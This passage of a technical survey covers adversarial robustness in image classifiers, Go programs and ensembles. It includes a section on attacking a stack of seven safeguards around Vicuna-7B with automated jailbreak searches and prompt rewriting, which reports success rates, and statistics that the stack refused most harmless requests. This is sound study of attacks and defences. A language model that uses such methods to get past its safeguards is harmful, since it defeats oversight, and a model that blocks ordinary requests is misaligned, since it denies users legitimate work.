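On harder datasets, robust accuracy is much lower. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench reaches 42.7% at 8/255. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the best score as 62.1%, with 78.8% clean accuracy. That model includes MeanSparse, an add-on whose CIFAR-10 scores fell by two to three points when evaluators adapted their attacks to it. The ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may also be too high.

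### How far scaling can go

Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a power law to the best robust accuracy at each level of training computation, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations):

accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01

On this curve, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02, which would take a model from 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions would rise almost ninefold.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more detailed law to a much larger range of runs. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of differing quality. If N is the number of weights and D the number of training images, the law predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

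L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is what remains when both are infinite. The quality of the images enters through their FID (Fréchet inception distance), a statistical measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, which would be zero for perfect images. The fitted values are:

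A = 6.69, α = 0.24, β = 0.23

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

For the record model, N is 366 million, D is 500 million and the FID is about 1.65. The three terms are then 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, for a total of about 0.70. A straight line fitted to the trained models converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

This gives 73.7%, almost exactly the measured figure. The agreement is partly luck, because the line predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

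Under the formula, scale alone can bring little further progress. Doubling the number of weights or images cuts the corresponding term by only about 15%, and both terms are already small. If both were zero, robust accuracy would reach only about 84% with images of the current quality. With perfect images, the remaining loss would be 0.48 and accuracy would level off at 89.8%, the paper's "plateau near 90%".

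Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to that plateau would take about 10^30 FLOPs even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, compared with a little over 10^21 for their record model. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Following the fitted formula, a developer would use this compute to train a network with trillions of weights on tens of trillions of 32-by-32-pixel images.

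The law predicted the loss well for two image generators left out of the fit, which is good evidence that it works within the range tested. The plateau lies far outside that range. No model in the study scored above 74%, so the researchers had to extrapolate both the loss curve and the line from loss to accuracy. They also tried other formulas, which give different predictions for larger runs. For 10^25 FLOPs and one of the better generators, three methods of fitting predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, or roughly 88%, 80% and 79% accuracy. The method that predicts 88% has no term for loss that remains at any scale, so it predicts no plateau. The evidence for slow progress is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact height of the plateau.

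### Three people, GPT-4 and 2,629 images

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals too.

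The people got about 64% of the attacked images right. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4's would be 85.3%. In some images the original object was no longer recognisable, while others clearly showed something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog.

The researchers also counted invalid images by a stricter rule. They accepted an image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. Removing them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

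This is decent evidence that the benchmark contains invalid images, because anyone can inspect the pictures, but it doesn't establish how many there are. The three people worked on the project, and they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often.

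The match with the scaling law could also be a coincidence. The human figure depends on images made to fool one network, whereas the plateau comes from extrapolating to an infinitely large network. A larger study with independent labellers and images made against several models would be a much better test.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained counterpart. Bunzel looked up such counterparts for the 186 robust models on RobustBench and calculated the gaps. The table gives the mean number of percentage points by which the robust models fell short:

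| Benchmark | Robust models | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The gap is smaller for the best recent models, but the CIFAR-10 record holder for robustness still misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. A developer who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the added robustness does not justify over twelve times as many errors in normal use.

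The averages by architecture are only rough. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, no one had published a score for an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture, so he used a related architecture instead. For example, he compared WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.3%. This probably understates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. Many robust models were trained on extra or synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which would also make the reduction look smaller than it is.

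Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.5%. The tables are more reliable, since they agree with RobustBench on the top CIFAR models.

Training the same network both normally and adversarially avoids the need for substitutes in the comparison. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this on ImageNet with three sizes of transformer. Clean accuracy was between 80.4% and 82.7% with ordinary training, and about ten percentage points lower with adversarial training. This drop is close to Bunzel's average for ImageNet, where he had exact matches throughout.

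### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the trade-off can come from the data, in which case no training method could avoid it. A simplified version of their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One input value equals the correct class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 values are almost pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other.

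A classifier that adds up the 10,000 weak values is almost never wrong, because their sum averages 500 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of only 100. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.1 can move all the averages from +0.05 to −0.05, making the weak values look exactly like those of the other class. A robust classifier has to rely only on the one strong value, which a change of 0.1 can't reverse. It is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. More data would not remove this trade-off, because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one use different information.

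Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which the two classes alternate in stripes as wide as the perturbation budget. A classifier that labels every unaltered input correctly fails on every input under attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

These examples prove that some datasets force a trade-off, but not that photographs do. People recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 images without losing accuracy on ordinary ones, which suggests that a classifier could do well at both. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) showed that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy simply because there is too little training data, even when a classifier exists that is perfect on both clean and attacked inputs. In the linear setting it analysed, adding unlabelled data removed this loss of accuracy.

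In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) attribute part of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the right answer changes. Their alternative definition made only a small difference. With a WideResNet-28-10 and a million synthetic images, it beat an earlier method by 1.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.3 in robust accuracy. With a WideResNet-70-16, it gained half a point of clean accuracy but lost almost a point of robust accuracy.

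Leaderboard results suggest that much of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. From 2019 to 2024, clean and robust accuracy rose together as developers added data and enlarged their networks. The weight on robustness in TRADES, β, also matters less than it did for Zhang and colleagues, who gained almost six points of robust accuracy by raising it. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 with 50 million synthetic images, robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%.

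*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on a robot's camera images less in larger networks, and suggested that still larger ones might match the accuracy of ordinary training. But ordinary training still gave the best accuracy in its experiments, as it nearly always does in Bunzel's comparison. Developers should therefore expect to lose several points of accuracy today, though nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable for images.

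### Attacks outside the training budget

Robustness from adversarial training carries over fairly well to new attack algorithms that use the same perturbation budget. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model was less than two percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Robustness carries over less reliably to a different budget or norm, because the training loss does not penalise errors on perturbations that are absent from training.

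Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 changes each colour value by at most 8 steps. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change ten values by 40 steps each and leave the rest unchanged, which takes the image well outside the training range. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard and reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points. This figure is a rough indication at best, because the paper's table of leaderboard scores lists one model at 64.6% robust accuracy, while RobustBench lists it at 60.7%.

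Larger budgets within the same norm also reduce robust accuracy quickly. For a small network trained with 10-step PGD on CIFAR-100, Lin measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 23.8% at 8/255, 10.9% at 16/255 and 4.1% at 32/255. Accuracy fell further with the "free" method on CIFAR-10, from 40.2% at 8/255 to zero at 16/255. Some decline is inevitable because a larger budget lets the attacker make more images that really belong to another class.

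### Go-playing systems

Many real attackers have no budget of this kind. Researchers can study such attackers in the board game Go, where only the rules limit them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to harden KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Go ought to favour the defender because the best programs play far better than any human, the attacker has few legal moves, and there is no basic conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit.

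An earlier team trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games. It played poor Go overall but led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones whose danger it did not detect. Amateurs can learn to see the danger easily. To train such an adversary, the attacker plays it against a frozen copy of the victim and may query the victim's network, but has no access to its weights.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that showed this cyclic attack. The hardened program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. Another adversary learned an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. After the developer added examples of the newer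 attacks to the training games, another cyclic adversary won 56% of games against the updated program, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, far more than the 64 at which it already plays at a superhuman level.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the victim's training games played against the latest adversary. The final victim beat all the adversaries it had trained against. Two new ones still defeated it:

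| Adversary | Share of the victim's training computation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further from the previous round | 26% | 42% at 65,536 positions per move |
| Trained without access to the earlier rounds | Under 5% | 81% at 512 positions per move |

Both used variants of the cyclic attack that look much the same to a human. The victim had learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general rule. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer did not help either, so the original architecture was not the cause of the vulnerability.

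Adversarial training made the attacks harder. The final victim lost less often when it searched more positions, and beating it at high search took the attacker more computation than beating the original. The comparison with image classifiers is limited because PGD training generates new attacks for every batch, while the Go victim faced only nine rounds. Denser training might teach it the general rule. But the defence seemed nearly complete against every adversary used in training, and it took a newly trained one to show how much of the weakness remained.

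## Combining several models or safeguards

Combining models or safeguards pays when they fail on different inputs. Suppose an attacker has to get one input past two safeguards, and the attack beats the first with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂. If ρ is the correlation between the two successes, the attacker beats both with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to the safeguards around language models, but it holds for any two events that either happen or don't. If two safeguards each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent (ρ = 0), the attacker succeeds 4% of the time. With ρ = 0.6, the figure is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. The second safeguard still helps, but it misses 68% of what the first has missed. A developer who multiplied the two failure rates would estimate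 the risk at less than a third of its actual value.

This calculation assumes that either safeguard alone can block the input. An image classifier always has to give an answer, so an ensemble of classifiers usually averages its members' probabilities or takes a majority vote. If three independent models are each wrong 20% of the time, at least two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. By comparison, two independent safeguards that each miss 20% of attacks would both miss only 0.2² = 4%. But when any safeguard can block an input, adding safeguards also blocks more harmless inputs. Seven independent safeguards that each wrongly block 5% of harmless inputs would together block about 30% of them.

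### Why independence fails under attack

An attacker can look for an input that every member of an ensemble gets wrong. This is easier because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which is called transfer. Networks trained separately on the same images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, which predict the labels well but change under a small perturbation. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes transfer to this overlap.

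Even if attacks did not transfer between an ensemble's members, an attacker could still run PGD on the average of their probabilities, because the averaged ensemble is a single model with a single gradient. The cat-or-dog classifier from the first section has 3,072 weights of ±0.01. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, with the same sign as the first's at exactly half of the positions. At a budget of 8/255, a perturbation made against the first classifier shifts its score by 0.96. It doesn't change the second classifier's score, because the effects at the matching and opposite positions cancel.

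An attacker who knows both classifiers can instead change only the 1,536 values where the signs match. This shifts both scores by 0.48. If both had given a cat image a score of 0.45, both now classify it as "dog", even though attacks on one don't transfer to the other.

Adding members makes this attack harder. With eight classifiers whose signs are random, the strongest attack on their average shifts it by only about 0.26. Diversity can therefore reduce the damage, but a low transfer rate between members does not measure how well the ensemble resists an attack on the whole.

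### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training produces a single model, despite its name. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to fix a problem with one-step adversarial training on ImageNet. An earlier team had trained an Inception v3 network (a common image classifier) against a one-step attack similar to FGSM. The network resisted that attack well when the examples were computed on the network itself, but examples transferred from ordinary networks fooled it more often. Adding a small random step before the direct attack raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Training had made the network's gradients misleading to the attack, a problem called gradient masking.

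To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues also used adversarial examples made against other networks, whose weights stayed fixed. For each batch, the training program picks at random either the current model or one of the fixed networks, attacks it, and replaces half of the batch with the results. The model can't weaken an attack on a network that it has no influence over. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256, about twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget:

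| Network | Training | Unaltered images | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
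| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The method reduced the damage from transferred examples. Adding a third fixed network lowered the error by only 0.6 points more, so most of the benefit came from generating attacks on networks separate from the one being trained, rather than from the variety of those networks. The Inception ResNet v2 version came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition where attackers had no access to the defended models.

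The new models did no better than the old one against attackers who had the weights. Tramèr and colleagues report similar error rates for both under attacks with several steps or a random first step. Their guarantee for transferred attacks covers only future attacks that are, on average, not much stronger than those used in training. The method is therefore a partial defence for a model whose weights stay secret. Some later papers use the same name for adversarially training the members of a voting ensemble, which is a different method.

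### Four ways to make members differ

A voting ensemble keeps all its members at prediction time. Several training methods try to make those members fail differently.

**ADP** (adaptive diversity promoting) comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). It encourages the members of an ensemble to differ in their lower-ranked predictions while leaving each member's top prediction alone. For a picture of a cat, one member might rank "dog" second, another "frog" and a third "truck". Ideally, an attack that moves the first member towards "dog" would move the others towards other classes, and "cat" would still win the vote. ADP trains all members together with a term that rewards both the logarithm of the diversity among these lower-ranked predictions and the entropy of the ensemble's predictions, which measures how widely they spread over the classes.

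**GAL**, a method that Kariyappa and Qureshi published in 2019, adds a loss that penalises cosine similarity between the members' gradients, which attacks follow. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Gradients at right angles stop attacks from transferring between linear models, but they don't stop a joint attack. The two cat-or-dog classifiers above are an example, since their cosine similarity is already 0.

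**TRS** (transferability reduced smooth) also pushes members' gradients towards right angles, and it makes each member's loss smoother, according to a short description in *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Smoothness matters because a gradient describes the loss at one point. If the gradient changes quickly nearby, two members can have unrelated gradients at the original image and similar ones a few PGD steps away.

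**DVERGE** looks for each member's weaknesses and trains the others not to share them. Suppose the training program draws a picture of a ship, x, and a picture of a cat, xₛ. It alters the cat, within a budget, until a hidden layer of member j responds to it much as it does to the ship:

x′ⱼ = the z that minimises ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fⱼ is the output of that layer. To a person, x′ⱼ still looks like a cat, but member j tends to call it a ship. The program then trains every other member i to give the correct label yₛ, "cat":

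min over member i of Σ L(i, x′ⱼ, yₛ), summed over all j ≠ i

The members take turns training, and DVERGE picks a new layer at random for each pass through the data. Unlike in adversarial training, no member trains on its own weaknesses, so each can keep fragile patterns that help it on ordinary images, as long as the other members don't rely on the same ones. Training three small networks took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, 11.5 hours with adversarial training and one hour with ordinary training, so DVERGE saves little computation over adversarial training.

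### From low transfer to robust accuracy

Yang and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples transfer between members of three-model ensembles on CIFAR-10. They took 1,000 test images that every member classified correctly, attacked one member with PGD at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255), and counted how many of the resulting images another member misclassified. The transfer rate was 3% to 6% with DVERGE and 60% to 70% with ADP. In the GAL ensemble, it was more than 80% in both directions between two of the members.

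Yet the three-member DVERGE ensemble had a robust accuracy of only 2.2% when Yang and colleagues attacked it directly at the same budget. The linear example predicts this kind of result. Perturbations made for one member almost never fooled another, but for nearly every image PGD could find a perturbation that fooled the ensemble.

Larger ensembles did somewhat better. The next table covers ensembles of eight small networks. For the transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues made adversarial examples against separate, ordinarily trained ensembles. They counted an image as correct only if the ensemble withstood all 30 adversarial versions of it.

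| Training | Clean accuracy | Transferred, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

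DVERGE is much better than ADP and GAL, and it lowers clean accuracy by only about three points. But at the usual perturbation budget, a direct attack still defeats it on almost nine images in ten. Its 65.0% accuracy under transferred attacks also depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. When Yang and colleagues made the adversarial examples against other DVERGE ensembles, accuracy fell to 32.0%.

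Adversarial training accounts for nearly all the white-box robustness in the table. Increasing the number of adversarially trained members from three to eight raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 only from 48.2% to 48.9%. Combining the two methods raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 8.1 points, so in this case diversity was mainly another way to trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

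ADP is the clearest failure of the four. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), ADP's developers had tested it with five white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then included it among the published defences to attack again, and Yang and colleagues cite that paper to support their conclusion that such ensembles remain highly non-robust.

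Their own measurements support this. *Beware the Black-Box* reasons that if ADP prevented transfer, examples made against a separate model should fail. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, such examples reduced the accuracy of every ADP ensemble to 0% at ε = 0.03. The eight-member ensemble also did slightly better against the direct attack than against the transferred examples. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, so the 2.5% in the table is probably too high.

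Evaluators can easily overestimate an ensemble's robustness by attacking it badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes from its work on a different ensemble that merging several networks into a single target is "extremely error-prone", but that a simple method often works once someone finds it.

### Do many weak defences add up to a strong one?

Researchers have also combined defences that are weak on their own. Abbasi and Gagné built the first ensemble defence against adversarial examples, using specialist models that were each responsible for some of the classes. He et al. (2017) broke it (Liao, Fang et al., 2020, *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*). Adaptive attacks later defeated more elaborate designs, including Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from several layers of one network.

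*ATHENA* (2020) argues the opposite, that enough different weak defences can make a strong one. It tested random ensembles of 2 to 14 defences drawn from a library of 22. Against one attack, the error rate of the worst-performing ensemble fell from 50% with 2 defences to 26% with 14. The paper concludes that a robust ensemble needs diverse members, but even if that is right, diversity may not be enough.

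Liao and colleagues tested a similar design, in which each member receives the image after a different transformation, such as a rotation or a blur. They wanted to know whether its robustness came from the transformations or from the number of members. When the transformations were ones an attacker can undo, such as shifts, flips and rotations, PGD examples made against one member fooled the others 59.7% of the time on average. Attacking a single member cut the ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%.

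They also combined the perturbations for all members into one. DeepFool is an attack that searches for the smallest change that moves an input across a class boundary. DeepFool examples made against one member had barely reduced the ensemble's accuracy, but the combined perturbation lowered it to about 20%.

When the transformations discarded information, as blurring or compression does, accuracy under PGD was about 50%, whether the ensemble took a vote, averaged its members' outputs or used one member chosen at random. Adding more members made little difference. Liao and colleagues concluded that the lost information provided most of the protection. The 50% may be too high, because they attacked these ensembles only with transferred examples and did not try to approximate the gradient through the transformation.

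### Recent ensembles

Since adversarial training provides most of the robustness, newer methods build on it. Li and colleagues propose CEAT, which makes the members of an adversarially trained ensemble pay attention to each other's disagreements. With three members a, b and c, the images on which b and c disagree are those where a's vote decides the result. When training a, CEAT therefore gives more weight to the images on which b and c assign different probabilities to the correct class:

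weight = e^(μ·|p_b − p_c|)

If b gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and c gives it 0.3, the weight with μ = 5 is about 20. If b and c give it the same probability, the weight is 1. The weight multiplies a penalty on the difference between a's outputs for the clean and the attacked image. A similar term for clean images protects accuracy on them.

Li and colleagues compared CEAT with six earlier methods on CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training to all of them:

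| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| LAFED | 86.9% | 49.2% | 46.0% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| CEAT | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

LAFED and FASTEN, two later methods, change what the ensemble members learn internally. CEAT has the best score, but its lead over FASTEN shrinks from almost eight points under PGD to four under AutoAttack. ADP scores ten points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is another hint that it hides gradients.

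These numbers are unimpressive next to those of single models. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from 2022, trained without added images, with 85.7% clean accuracy and 52.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison doesn't prove that ensembling adds nothing, because the ensembles' members may have been much smaller networks, as Yang and colleagues' were. But only three of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard are labelled as ensembles, and two of those combine a robust model with an accurate one. Someone with a fixed amount of computation would probably do better to train one larger model on more data.

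Researchers still report very large gains from ensembles outside image classification. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. An adversarially trained ensemble cut the average attack success rate, here the share of altered malicious samples that pass as normal traffic, from 41% to 3%. All of the adversarial samples came from attacks on one substitute network, so the 3% may be a poor guide to how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who targets it directly. The DVERGE ensemble, for example, scored 65.0% under transferred attacks but 10.7% under direct ones.

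### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

Two of the ensembles on RobustBench have a different purpose, which is to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. They combine an ordinarily trained network, which is very accurate but has no robustness, with an adversarially trained one. Suppose the robust model has weight α in the average and the accurate model has weight 1 − α. Under attack, the accurate model may give a wrong class a probability of 100%. The right class still wins if the robust model's lead for it, measured in probability, is larger than

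(1 − α) / α

With α = 0.6, the robust model needs a lead of 0.67. If it gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1 on an attacked image, the average is still higher for "cat", at 0.48 to 0.46. On an unaltered image, the robust model might narrowly rank the wrong class first, giving "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.4. If the accurate model gives "cat" 0.99, the average corrects the mistake.

This works only if the robust model is confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. MixedNUTS, published in 2024, transforms the robust model's outputs before mixing them, in order to widen this difference, and needs no further training. Adaptive smoothing, from the same year, adds a small network that sets the weight separately for each image. The comparison model in the table, from 2023, has the same design as the robust half of both mixtures and used the same number of synthetic images:

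| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 alone | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |

MixedNUTS loses about one point of robust accuracy and makes over a quarter fewer errors on unaltered images. The MixedNUTS developers measured robust accuracy with a version of AutoAttack that they adapted to the mixture, which makes the result more credible than most ensemble results. For a developer who can run two networks, this is a better trade-off than most changes to the training loss have offered, although the combined system is no more robust than its robust model alone.

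### Votes between certified models

Certificates still hold when an attacker targets all the members of an ensemble at once. If a proof shows that two of three members classify an image correctly under every change within the budget, no attacker with that budget can change the outcome of the vote on that image.

How much this helps depends on which images the certificates cover. Suppose each of the three members has a certified accuracy of 60%. If all three certify the same images, the vote also has a certified accuracy of 60%. If the certificates fall independently, the figure is 64.8%. It could be as high as 90% if every certified image had exactly two certificates, or as low as 40% if 40% of images had all three and the rest had only one. It is reasonable to test for independence here because the overlap is fixed by the models and the images, and the attacker cannot change it.

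### Seven safeguards around a language model

Developers often place several safeguards around one language model and expect each to catch what the others miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that nobody had measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs. They built a stack of seven around Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a small open model:

- a guard model, which is a second language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers
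- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a filter for text that the main model finds improbable
- a filter for unusual tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads
- a standing instruction that encourages refusals
- an aggregator that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority

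The researchers used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each combination of request and safeguard, they ran an automated search for a successful prompt three times, taking the safeguard into account. Without any safeguard, the search succeeded in 74% of attempts.

They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Requests that get past both safeguards | Attack each safeguard separately, with its own prompts |
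| Prompts that get past both safeguards | Give both safeguards the same prompt |
| Success against the assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards together |

The ρ in the identity at the start of this section refers to shared prompts. Attacking each safeguard separately shows only which requests are vulnerable, because a prompt that beats one safeguard may fail against the other.

When the researchers attacked the safeguards separately, the 15 pairs that excluded the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations don't by themselves show a large shared weakness, because two independent runs of the same search against the undefended model had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this control by more than 0.026, which is less than the spread of the three estimates behind the control (0.56 to 0.66). Much of the agreement arose because some requests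 are easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation.

The study therefore found no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond what the requests and the attack already explain, but it did not find that they are independent either. The correlations are too noisy for a developer to use them to choose which safeguards to combine.

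The measurements on shared prompts were also misleading because four of the seven safeguards let nearly all of the 800 test prompts through to the model unchanged. Two of these had a correlation of 1 with each other only because neither blocked anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in every such comparison, which makes inactive safeguards easy to spot.

The three ways of estimating joint success gave different results for the pair of text filters. The search beat one filter on 72% of attempts and the other on 74%. If these successes were independent, it would beat both 53% of the time. Counting the requests on which both separate attacks succeeded gives 65%. A joint attack on both filters succeeded 72% of the time, as often as the attack on the first filter alone, so the second filter added no protection.

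Combining six safeguards without the guard model reduced the attack's success rate to 57%, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. The predicted rate, based on measuring each safeguard separately, was 47%. Adding the guard model reduced the rate to 2.3%, hardly different from the 3.0% for the guard model alone. The guard model was weaker against an attack in which another language model rewrote the prompts. That attack succeeded 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts per request.

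The stack also made the model much less useful to ordinary users. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards change what the main model reads or how it answers, so safeguards can together cause refusals that none causes alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

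Both models in the study are small and date from 2023, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for current systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claim about frontier models, commercial safeguards or conversations longer than one turn. They chose Vicuna-7B-v1.5 because it refuses relatively little, and a correlation cannot be calculated for a safeguard that never fails. When they repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, none of 300 attempts got past the full stack, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts.

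## Dropout and other randomness at prediction time

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units (artificial neurons) for each training image, usually to reduce overfitting. At a dropout rate of r, each unit in the chosen layer has probability r of outputting zero. The training program divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − r to keep the layer's average output the same. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with n units subject to dropout as a collection of 2ⁿ smaller networks that share weights. Each training image updates one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off for prediction and use the whole network.

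Dropout by itself does not make a network robust. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks at several dropout rates and attacked them with dropout on and off at prediction time. Neither setting made them more robust than a network trained without dropout. The researchers suspect that dropout training makes all the smaller networks compute nearly the same thing, so a perturbation that fools one would fool most of the others.

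Dropout barely weakens the attack on the cat-or-dog classifier from the first section. Suppose a random mask removes half of the 3,072 input values and the program doubles the rest. The perturbation that shifted the score by 0.96 without dropout still shifts it by 0.96 on average, and the shift varies by only about 0.017 from one mask to the next. It varies so little because the attack makes thousands of tiny changes, and any random half of them has about the same effect as any other.

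A developer can also leave dropout on and average the predictions over many masks. For the linear classifier, this average is the original score, so robustness doesn't change. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) found some improvement in robustness on deep networks, but did not claim that dropout alone is a convincing defence.

### Flagging images on which the masks disagree

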